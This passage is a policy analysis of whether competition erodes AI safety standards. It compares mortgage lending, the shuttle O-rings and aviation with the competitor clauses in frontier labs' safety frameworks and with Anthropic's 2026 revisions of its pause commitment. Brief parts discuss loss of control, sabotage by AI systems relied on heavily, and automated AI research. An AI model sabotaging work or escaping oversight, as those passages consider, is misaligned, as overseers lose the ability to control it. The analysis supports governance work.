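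The evidence on the fifth link is mixed. Where applications were falling, the researchers found no significant relationship between applications and denial rates. A ratchet could explain this, because standards that drop in a boom would not recover when it ends, but so could having too few shrinking markets in the data. However, subprime denial rates rose somewhat in 2006. The mortgage market therefore shows that competition helped lower standards, but not that each reduction caused the next.

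### Why an airline can't cite a worse competitor

Airlines also compete hard, but in the example from Williams and colleagues, a competitor's worse safety record doesn't excuse an airline from meeting the regulator's minimum, because that minimum doesn't depend on how competitors perform. A crash at another airline is more likely to make the regulator ask whether the minimum is high enough.

A comparison in Feynman's appendix shows the value of an outside standard. To certify an aircraft engine for a given period, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted two sample engines to run twice that long without failure, and it counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA seems to have started with the same rule for the shuttle's main engines. Blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, so the rule would have limited their use to about 690 seconds, but NASA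 set the limit at 1,375. Its defenders then argued that a cracked blade counted as a failure only if it broke completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

Like NASA, the FAA was considering a looser rule that would allow for the time a crack takes to grow. But the FAA would have set strict conditions, which NASA did not: careful analysis, proven models and thoroughly tested materials, none of which existed for the shuttle's engine.

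The contrast is limited because Williams and colleagues offer the airline as a thought experiment and don't study how airlines behave under pressure. The shuttle's engine was also far more experimental than an airliner's. Still, aviation is a counterexample to the idea that competition alone must make safety standards relative. AI development largely lacks an authority like aviation's, which sets one minimum for everybody and can ground those who miss it.

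### How far the comparison with AI goes

Cases from other fields can show that a mechanism exists and what traces it leaves. The O-ring records suggest that it is useful to check what each decision was compared against. If an AI company compares a new model only with the last one it approved, an auditor should ask what standard the first model in the series had to meet. The mortgage lending case suggests comparing similar companies that faced different amounts of competition. Neither case shows how likely AI standards are to erode, since researchers chose both because something had gone badly wrong.

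That comparison of companies would be hard to make in AI. The mortgage data included 387 areas in which competition changed at different times, and a typical metropolitan area had more than 200 lenders. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they all face the same rivals at once. Their small number may make restraint easier, though, because a few companies can watch one another and reach an agreement more easily than hundreds of lenders could.

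Mistakes also come to light at different speeds. Where mortgage standards fell most, more borrowers fell behind on their payments, so lenders and investors could see the damage within a few years. The harm that AI capability thresholds are meant to prevent may come without such warning. NASA let its standards slip even though its own crews and spacecraft were at stake. An AI developer's mistakes would mostly harm outsiders, much as a lender's bad loans mostly harm others once it has sold them.

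Each shuttle flight used nearly the same design as the one before, so past flights were at least partly relevant to the next. A new AI model can have abilities that no earlier model had, so its predecessor's safe record is weaker evidence of its safety than past flights were for the O-rings.

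## What AI companies' written safety policies allow

Several AI companies have described in advance how a rival's model could justify weaker safeguards on their own. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025. At least six of them compared their own models with competitors', explicitly or implicitly.

| Framework | What triggers it | What the company may do | Proof, notice or floor in the passage |
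|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions | Consultation with government |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Make its own adoption depend on theirs | None |
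| Meta, February 2025 | An attack could happen without Meta's model | Treat its model as below the "critical" threshold | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | Rate its model's dangerous ability lower | None |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | Treat its model as below the threshold | None |
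| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards in that area | Five conditions, including public notice and a floor |

### From an emergency exception to a competitor clause

Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only in consultation with government authorities. Its example was a bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI would help to stop it.

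The October 2024 clause is much easier to satisfy. A rival need only have passed a threshold, or be on track to do so soon, and be acting in a way that poses "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic could therefore lower its safeguards because of a crossing that it had wrongly predicted. It would no longer have to consult the government first. It promised to invest significantly in persuading US officials to regulate, but not to remain safer than the rival. Anthropic kept this clause in its May 2025 revision, then rewrote the policy in 2026.

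### The policies of February 2025

Google DeepMind's original framework, from May 2024, made no comparison with competitors. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. This condition was the broadest in the six frameworks, because it applied to the protocols as a whole and could take effect even if no rival had built a dangerous model.

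Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which published their first frameworks in the same month, made the comparison earlier, when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. A Meta model meets the "critical" threshold only if a specified attack "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival's model already makes the attack possible, Meta's model stays below that threshold however capable it is. The framework then never requires the safeguards for critical models, so Meta doesn't need to waive them. Two companies with equally dangerous models could both apply this definition and truthfully conclude that neither model was critical, much as each owner in the asbestos mines example could deny having made a difference. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. Meta's lower thresholds, as METR quotes them, depend on how much help a model gives,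 so the same model could still count as high risk.

Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools and information currently available, and explicitly counts open-weight models among them. Amazon considers whether a model gives material help beyond public research or existing tools, "such as internet search". Existing tools might include other AI models, but the wording is ambiguous, so Amazon's policy is the weakest example of the six.

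OpenAI and Google DeepMind use fixed baselines for at least some of their thresholds. OpenAI compares biological ability with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, in METR's excerpt, uses a baseline without generative AI. Their models can therefore cross a threshold even if every competitor has already crossed it, and outsiders can ask what happened to the safeguards. Meta, by contrast, might never record a crossing under its definition.

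### OpenAI's five conditions

OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, had no competitor clause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced one under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

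1. It can "rigorously confirm" that the rival has such a model and lacks comparable safeguards.
2. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.
5. It shares information to support that claim.

Because the permission is limited to one area, a rival's carelessness about cyberattacks would not excuse weaker safeguards against biological weapons. But OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a rise in smaller harms would not stop it from weakening its safeguards. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee, and no outsider has to agree. The conditions also don't specify how much safer than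 the rival OpenAI must be, when the permission ends, or whether OpenAI must restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The relevant clause in OpenAI's framework does cover Critical models, but the framework also requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a rival's release could end that halt. The clause is broader than Fortune's summary in one respect, because a rival only has to develop the model, not release it.

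The framework contains a second comparison with competitors, which has received less attention. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the model's ability, the associated risks, the safeguards, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To judge that baseline, it reviews rivals' dangerous models and any public evidence of their safeguards. This passage includes none of the five conditions. The group could therefore conclude that modest safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, partly because a rival's model is already out, and recommend release without announcing any adjustment.

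OpenAI doesn't say that the five conditions were meant to govern every comparison of this kind, or that a higher baseline risk might make the group more cautious. The group's standard is also loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough. If the normal standard is that unclear, it is difficult to tell when OpenAI has lowered it.

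### Revisions since September 2025

In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed the sentence that made its adoption of its framework's protocols depend on others. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still lets the company compare its models with rivals'. When it decides whether it can release a model that could help attackers, it may consider whether similar models are already available with few safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept security for a model's weights that matches the security of similar models.

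The revision also seems to have removed a protection. The earlier version quoted by the Frontier Model Forum allowed weaker security only if the comparable models had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The corresponding September 2025 passage, as Williams and colleagues reproduce it, requires only that those models be publicly available and have similar abilities and weaker security.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps both comparisons in version 3.1, which was published in April and was still the newest version on the company's own list in late July. This version is slightly stricter than the 2025 one because it presents its criteria for accepting a risk as conditions rather than examples. The conditions are still flexible, because the company can "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent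 analysis, calls the update an improvement overall but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations and contains no competitor clause, but the Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together, but did not mention the competitor clause. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels in November, when it classed GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

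Elon Musk's company xAI was not among the six in October 2025. METR's survey of December 2025 describes xAI's Risk Management Framework as relying heavily on benchmark scores. A fixed score doesn't change when a competitor releases a model, so it should be harder to relax by pointing to that model. But xAI says it "may utilize" its thresholds, so it can depart from them without a competitor clause. The same survey still quotes Meta's definition, which is based on what a model would "uniquely enable".

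### The EU Code and California's law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how signatories can comply with the EU AI Act. It distinguishes security measures, which protect a model from theft, from safety measures, which limit the harm it can do in use. According to Williams and colleagues, a company may apparently compare its security with that of open-weight models under the code. This makes sense for a model no more capable than one anybody can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Google DeepMind's rule is broader because it isn't limited to open-weight models.

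For safety measures, Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the Code allows companies to compare themselves with competitors. The Code's rules on risk levels don't resolve the question. The passage that METR quotes requires companies to define these levels by what a model can do, which suggests that a rival's release should not change a model's level. But companies may also include estimates of risk in the definitions, and those estimates could depend on what else is available.

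The Code uses another kind of comparison to reduce paperwork. OpenAI says it need not update its report on a model if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. Small declines in safety could accumulate under such a rule, depending on which models can serve as the reference.

Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer has to comply with the safety framework it publishes. If that framework contains a competitor clause, the developer can lower its safeguards and still comply; otherwise, it may have to amend the framework first. OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, which has no such clause, as its framework under the law. Its Preparedness Framework does have one, but invoking it would not by itself excuse OpenAI from its promise in the Frontier Governance Framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. That promise may not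 constrain OpenAI much, however, because OpenAI judges what is acceptable.

### Why strict safeguards might achieve little

Three of the companies argue that safeguards can do less good when competitors don't adopt them. Anthropic's October 2024 clause describes the additional risk from lowering its safeguards as "small" once a rival has passed the threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI writes that such a rival would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce risk. Google DeepMind argues that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

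Suppose 100 people a year try to get help with a biological weapon. Company A's safeguards stop 20% of them, and company B's stop 90%. If all 100 know about A's model and can easily use it, they will, and 80 will get help. B could weaken its safeguards to stop only 50%, and the number would still be 80. Its strict safeguards would cost money, delay releases and annoy legitimate biologists without stopping any attackers.

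To rely on this argument, a company must establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues set out these three steps and note that no company explains how it would carry them out. If a company has an 80% chance of being right about each, and its errors are independent, its chance of being right about all three is about 51%.

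For the first step, a company might rely on a rival's announcements, but these can exaggerate a model's abilities or report tests that aren't comparable. The company could also test the rival's model itself. When OpenAI evaluates its own models, it uses a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It can't obtain such a version of a rival's closed model, so if that model refuses to answer a dangerous question, OpenAI may not know whether the model could have answered. If the model gives accurate and dangerous instructions, a tester learns that it has the ability and that its refusals are weak. Testers can therefore most easily confirm the cases that best fit the clause, at least for refusals.

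The second step is harder because refusals are only one safeguard. OpenAI's list of safeguards includes monitoring that catches malicious users before they can do unacceptable harm, and checks on who gets access. A tester who obtains a dangerous answer may not learn whether the rival would have noticed an attacker and closed the account.

The third step depends on how much extra risk counts as meaningful. Anthropic used the word "small" and OpenAI uses "meaningfully", but neither company gives a figure.

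### Three conditions for misuse

The example of A and B assumed that every attacker would use A's model. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which lowering B's safeguards would not change the risk of misuse, even if the two models are equally capable.

The first condition is *awareness*. Attackers must know about A's model and what it can do. Suppose 30 of the 100 attackers have heard only of B's model. Before B relaxes its safeguards, 56 of the other 70 get help from A's model and 3 of the 30 get help from B's, for a total of 59. After B reduces its safeguards to 50%, 15 of the 30 get help and the total rises to 71. That is an increase of a fifth, although B's safeguards are still much stronger than A's. B could therefore meet OpenAI's fourth condition, that it stay more protective than its rival, but fail the second, that it not meaningfully increase risk.

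The promise of public notice complicates this condition. A company that announces that a rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected may alert attackers to that model, and it also tells them that its own model has become easier to misuse. It could give regulators the details privately and publish a vaguer statement, but the public would then have less information for checking the company's decision.

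The second condition is *low switching costs*. Williams and colleagues think attackers can probably switch easily in most cases. However, if A's model were open-weight and the 30 attackers in the example knew about it but couldn't run it, the result would be the same as if they had never heard of it.

The third condition, *no complementarities*, means that attackers gain nothing by using both models. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold and cite a 2024 paper by Jones and colleagues, *Adversaries can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Suppose an attack requires two kinds of help, and A's model is good only at the first and B's only at the second. An attacker has an 80% chance of getting the first kind of help from A. If B's safeguards block 90% of attempts, the chance of getting both kinds is 8%. If they block only 50%, it is 40%. Weakening B's safeguards therefore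 makes the attacker five times as likely to get both, even though A's safeguards were already far weaker.

If any of the three conditions fails, B's decision adds risk, though possibly not much, because attackers who cannot find or run A's model may also be less capable of carrying out an attack. The conditions are therefore most likely to hold for sophisticated groups, but OpenAI's threshold for High biological ability concerns novices.

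### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about misuse depends on attackers seeking out the weakest model. It doesn't cover accidents, such as the harmful health advice in the earlier example, which increase with the number of users. Someone who becomes delusional after long conversations with a chatbot didn't choose it for its weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues add that structural harms, which arise as AI changes the institutions and incentives around it, might also grow with each additional risky model.

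Unlike misuse, loss of control doesn't require an attacker, and a second risky model could double the chance of it. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration in releasing a model that attackers could misuse, but not in deploying one that could accelerate AI research, which Google DeepMind links to a reduced ability to manage AI risks generally. The company can still match others' security in both cases. OpenAI's clause makes no such distinction and covers self-improvement, the category OpenAI connects with losing control of AI. OpenAI would still have to judge that the total risk of severe harm had not meaningfully increased, and that judgment would be very hard to defend for self-improvement.

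### The case for having a clause

The best argument for a competitor clause is that a careful company can make the world less safe by losing users to a careless one. Suppose B, the careful company, has 10 million users, and its model seriously harms one in every million a year with strict safeguards and two in every million with looser ones. The model of A, the careless company, harms ten in every million. If strict safeguards drive 3 million of B's users to A, 37 people are harmed a year. If B relaxes its safeguards and keeps all its users, 20 are. The argument works even for accidents, but in this example only if strict safeguards would drive away more than about a ninth of B's users. Extra checks on people who ask about advanced virology would hardly drive away that many, while frequent refusals of ordinary medical questions might.

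Safeguards can also be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A company could perhaps prevent more harm by spending some of that money on defences against attacks that a rival's model has already made easier.

There is also a good argument for writing the exception down. All the companies in METR's survey can revise their frameworks, so leaving out a competitor clause doesn't prevent a company from lowering its safeguards. The company can still rewrite the requirement, interpret it loosely, or avoid strict promises from the start. A clause like OpenAI's at least commits the company in advance to explain the change, announce it publicly and keep safeguards at or above a minimum level. Anthropic's original exception had the further advantage of covering the case in which never relaxing safeguards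 is hardest to defend, while excluding ordinary competition.

These arguments support a narrow clause with strong conditions more than they support the clauses companies wrote. They also don't show that each company should decide for itself when a rival has released it from its commitments. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed common rules in November 2026, under which developers would demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. No safety framework that Williams and colleagues examined had openly given competitive disadvantage as a reason for comparing models with rivals'. Companies would have much less need for a competitor clause if every developer had to meet the same requirement.

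### A ratchet in the texts?

Within seven months of Anthropic's October 2024 clause, five other companies had published frameworks that compared their models with rivals' or could be read that way. This looks like a ratchet, with each company's exception making the next one easier to adopt. There is some evidence that the companies read each other's policies. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's updated policy, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for which risks to track. Both documents already contained a comparison with other models.

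But neither acknowledgement concerns the competitor clause. One of OpenAI's criteria that Meta's framework helped inform is that a harm must be "net new". OpenAI judges this against the tools available without frontier AI, such as those of 2021, so its baseline here is firmer than Meta's.

Several of the five links are also missing. None of the passages mentions a rival that had crossed a threshold. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks, so they had no earlier written standard to lower. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added a comparison with competitors to a framework that had lacked one or had allowed it only in an emergency. Google DeepMind later removed its broadest condition. Williams and colleagues found that more than half of the organisations with a framework had no such comparison.

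Shared pressures explain this pattern at least as well. The companies were competing in one market, faced the same uncertainty about rivals, and had in many cases promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework, so they could have arrived at similar exceptions without any of them reacting to another's. The published texts don't show whether someone at OpenAI argued for a clause because Anthropic had one, though internal drafts might.

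The clauses could still contribute to a future ratchet, because they allow one company's release to count in another's decision. Suppose Meta releases an open-weight model with few safeguards because it has concluded that a rival already makes the relevant attack possible. Microsoft can include that model in its baseline. Google DeepMind can cite it when deciding whether its own next release adds much risk, and OpenAI's safety group can consider all three. Williams and colleagues point to the first part of this sequence. They note that Meta also weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release it, which could lead to weaker safeguards and then affect companies that compare themselves with Meta.

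A clause that permits a company to lower its safeguards doesn't show that the company has done so. Evidence of that would have to come from its releases and testing. If OpenAI keeps its promise of public notice, the absence of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't invoked its competitor clause. The absence of an announcement is much weaker evidence about the other comparison in OpenAI's framework, or about Google DeepMind's, because those let a company weigh a rival's model as one of several considerations without ever announcing that it changed the decision.

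## Anthropic's withdrawal of its unilateral pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released a rewritten version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the company had promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It now promises to hold a model back only in certain situations, depending on how close its competitors are and how careful they can show they are. Anthropic explained the change by pointing to what competitors might do, which makes the case a good test of the ratchet claim.

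### From a promise with an exception to an exception with a promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the original commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If Anthropic couldn't build those measures in time, it would have to stop, even if no other developer did.

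Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the old policy as a promise the company made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That slightly overstates it, because the policy had contained a competitor clause since October 2024.

The biggest change is in what Anthropic must do by default when it finishes a dangerous model before its safeguards are ready. The old policy required it to wait unless it could show that the exception applied. The new policy lets it proceed unless it can show that a situation requiring delay applies, so it no longer has to wait when it knows little about its rivals.

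### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Version 3.0 names four dangerous abilities. For each, Anthropic lists what it plans to do whatever its competitors do, and what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation by itself? |
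|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections, called ASL-3, or stronger ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Helping expert-backed teams to make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security | No stated expectation |
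| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Publish its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating research, including AI research | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and better attacks on its own safeguards | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders (even the chief executive) and the AI's own goals | No guarantee, though it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk |

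ASL-3 includes classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users and rewards for outsiders who find ways around a model's restrictions. For the more advanced weapons, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic doesn't promise that level in its own plan for such models.

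Many of Anthropic's plans are goals in its published Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company says they are "not hard commitments" but targets on which it will openly grade itself. Such targets can still produce results. One was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. But meeting this research goal didn't require Anthropic to give up a release, so it is little evidence of how the company would treat a goal that did.

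Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. If it finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because other developers' systems pose that risk anyway, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison was a major factor in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a formal role in the company's governance.

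Anthropic's rules require more explanation and more senior approval than OpenAI's competitor clause, but they set no minimum standard like OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival. Anthropic could truthfully report that the total risk is high and its own share is small, obtain the two approvals, and proceed. Readers of the report would at least see the accumulated risk, which an assessment of only the risk Anthropic adds would leave out.

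### When Appendix A requires delay

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, which describes three scenarios. Two of them can require a delay, but only for "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under the appendix, a model that could help experts design a new pathogen but couldn't speed up AI research that much would never trigger a mandatory delay, even if Anthropic were years ahead.

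In the first scenario, *Anthropic in the lead*, the company has or will imminently have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. Suppose the safeguards need nine months of work and the nearest rival is six months behind. Anthropic's lead would stop being significant in less than six months, and it could then go ahead with the safeguards unfinished. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

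The second scenario is *Competitors have strong safety measures*. It requires strong evidence about *all* the competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will. If they can all make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it does. This pushes standards up, because Anthropic can't be less careful than the rest of the industry.

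The third, *general upleveling*, applies if even one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could also adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make "a significant effort" to catch up, but it need not delay anything in the meantime. This is like a competitor clause in reverse, and it still holds if another company is careless.

| Situation once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model | What Appendix A requires |
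|---|---|
| No rival is close | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Every close rival can show strong safeguards | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| Some close rivals can show strong safeguards, but one can't | Effort to adopt better safeguards, but no delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how careful its close rivals are | Its own best judgement |

The third row shows the gap, which is that a single careless rival can release Anthropic from any duty to delay, even if its two other close rivals are exemplary. Anthropic's own plans still apply, so it doesn't adopt the careless company's standards. But for the most dangerous models, those plans fall furthest short of what Anthropic recommends to the industry.

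Even if three rivals are all careful, Anthropic might not be obliged to wait, because it needs strong evidence about each. If it has an independent 70% chance of getting that evidence for each rival, it has only about a one-in-three chance of getting it for all three. A lack of evidence about a rival therefore tends to remove the obligation to wait under Appendix A, whereas under OpenAI's clause it keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place. Anthropic says it will use its judgement in such cases and hopes developers will make their safety work easier for outsiders to assess.

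If every developer adopted the same appendix, one careless company near the frontier would free all the others from having to wait under the second scenario. Standards would drop suddenly and then stop at each company's own plans. Each company would have relaxed its standards only once, which is not yet a ratchet. Restoring the standards would be harder, because even if the careless company reformed, B would have to wait only if it had evidence that C was careful, and C only if it had the same evidence about B. Each could keep releasing models until the other provided that evidence.

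### Four revisions

Anthropic (2026) said on its update page that readers had found two passages in version 3.0 unclear. In April, version 3.1 therefore stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, repeats this assurance and adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. This doesn't replace the withdrawn commitment, since any company may pause voluntarily. The three scenarios are unchanged.

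Version 3.2 slightly strengthened outside oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction, but it also reduced the number of employees who see the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model previously reached it if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new threshold is looser in requiring more ability, since the model must be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but stricter in that damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough. The current text also compares the model's help with what a team could do in a world with only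 the best AI models of 2023. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release can't move the threshold, though it can still affect what Anthropic does once a model has crossed it, as in OpenAI's framework.

The threshold for automated AI research matters more here, because it determines when a model counts as highly capable and so when Appendix A can require delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) dropped the comparison with 2018 to 2024 and defined a dramatic acceleration as twice the progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also required progress to be twice the fastest that the company had sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.

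Suppose a measure of AI ability would rise by 5 points a year without AI's help, rose by 8 points a year in its fastest earlier stretch, and now rises by 11. The current rate meets the doubling requirement in version 3.1, because it is more than twice 5, but not the one in version 3.4, because it is less than twice 8. Version 3.4 also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely" to bring still greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it could.

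Anthropic says it raised the threshold so that it would mark the point when AI systems start dramatically improving their successors. If AI's contribution only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress would stay steady, and the company would not expect a runaway acceleration. Anthropic is making an argument about measurement and doesn't mention any competitor. Even so, it may have been close to the old threshold when it made the change.

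### A crossing by expectation

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

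On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic declared the threshold met. The prospectus, which Zinner quotes, based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. The revised definition allows this because it covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one was about a single model and the declaration was about the company's research as a whole.

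They do make Appendix A harder to apply. The appendix covers highly capable *models*, meaning those that Anthropic concludes cross the threshold. But the November decision rests on the pace of progress across several models, some of which don't exist yet, so Anthropic could argue that no particular model qualifies. The more natural reading is that Anthropic expects to develop such a model soon, and the first scenario covers models that it "will imminently develop".

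Anthropic's obligations then depend on its rivals. If it has clear evidence that none of them is close, it must delay until it can show that the risk is contained. If they are close and all demonstrably careful, it must match their care. If one is close and careless, the appendix requires no delay. The company told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that when the company postponed training its next model later that month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the step as proactive.

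According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic is considering a further change to the policy that would preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

### The weakest would set the pace

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

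That admission covers only the situation in which a developer has paused and others have carried on without strong safeguards. Anthropic doesn't claim that no rival has ever crossed a threshold carelessly, but it doesn't name one or base its argument on an observed crossing. It changed its policy because of how it expected rivals to behave, a possibility that Koessler and colleagues had raised in 2024.

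The argument depends on numbers that Anthropic doesn't give. Suppose its rivals together create a 10% risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's models would add 2 percentage points. Continuing then makes the world safer only if Anthropic's research, example and lobbying reduce the rivals' risk by more than a fifth. That could be true, particularly if other companies adopt its safety techniques, but it is harder to believe the more dangerous Anthropic's models become. If they added 5 points, Anthropic would have to cut the rivals' risk by more than half.

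Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that this influence, which he calls a "Race to the Top," is strong. He says it works partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has an obvious interest in believing it. If he is right, though, the old pause commitment was also a practice that recruits could cite and rivals might have felt pressure to match. Anthropic should then also worry that rivals will follow its retreats.

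The stated reason also doesn't explain the whole change. If careless rivals were the only problem, Anthropic could have kept a duty to delay any dangerous model for as long as it had a clear lead. It kept that duty only for models that automate or greatly accelerate research. It plans safeguards against biological weapons, but doesn't promise to hold a model back until the company meets its own recommendation to the industry.

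### Was the old promise ever binding?

Anthropic arguably gave up very little. The policy was voluntary, the company could rewrite it, and it alone decided what level of risk was acceptable. The competitor clause had offered a way out since 2024. In May 2025, the month in which it first applied its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic also amended the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, having previously explicitly excluded only those working for a state. It said that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but the timing shows how easily a company can change a rule it wrote for itself.

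The promise still seems to have influenced what Anthropic did, including its early use of ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. In version 3.0, the company counts the old policy's "forcing function" as a success, meaning that a public requirement made different teams finish difficult work on time. A promise that a company can withdraw also has some force if withdrawing it is embarrassing. Anthropic had to publish and defend the new text, and critics were still bringing it up eight months later.

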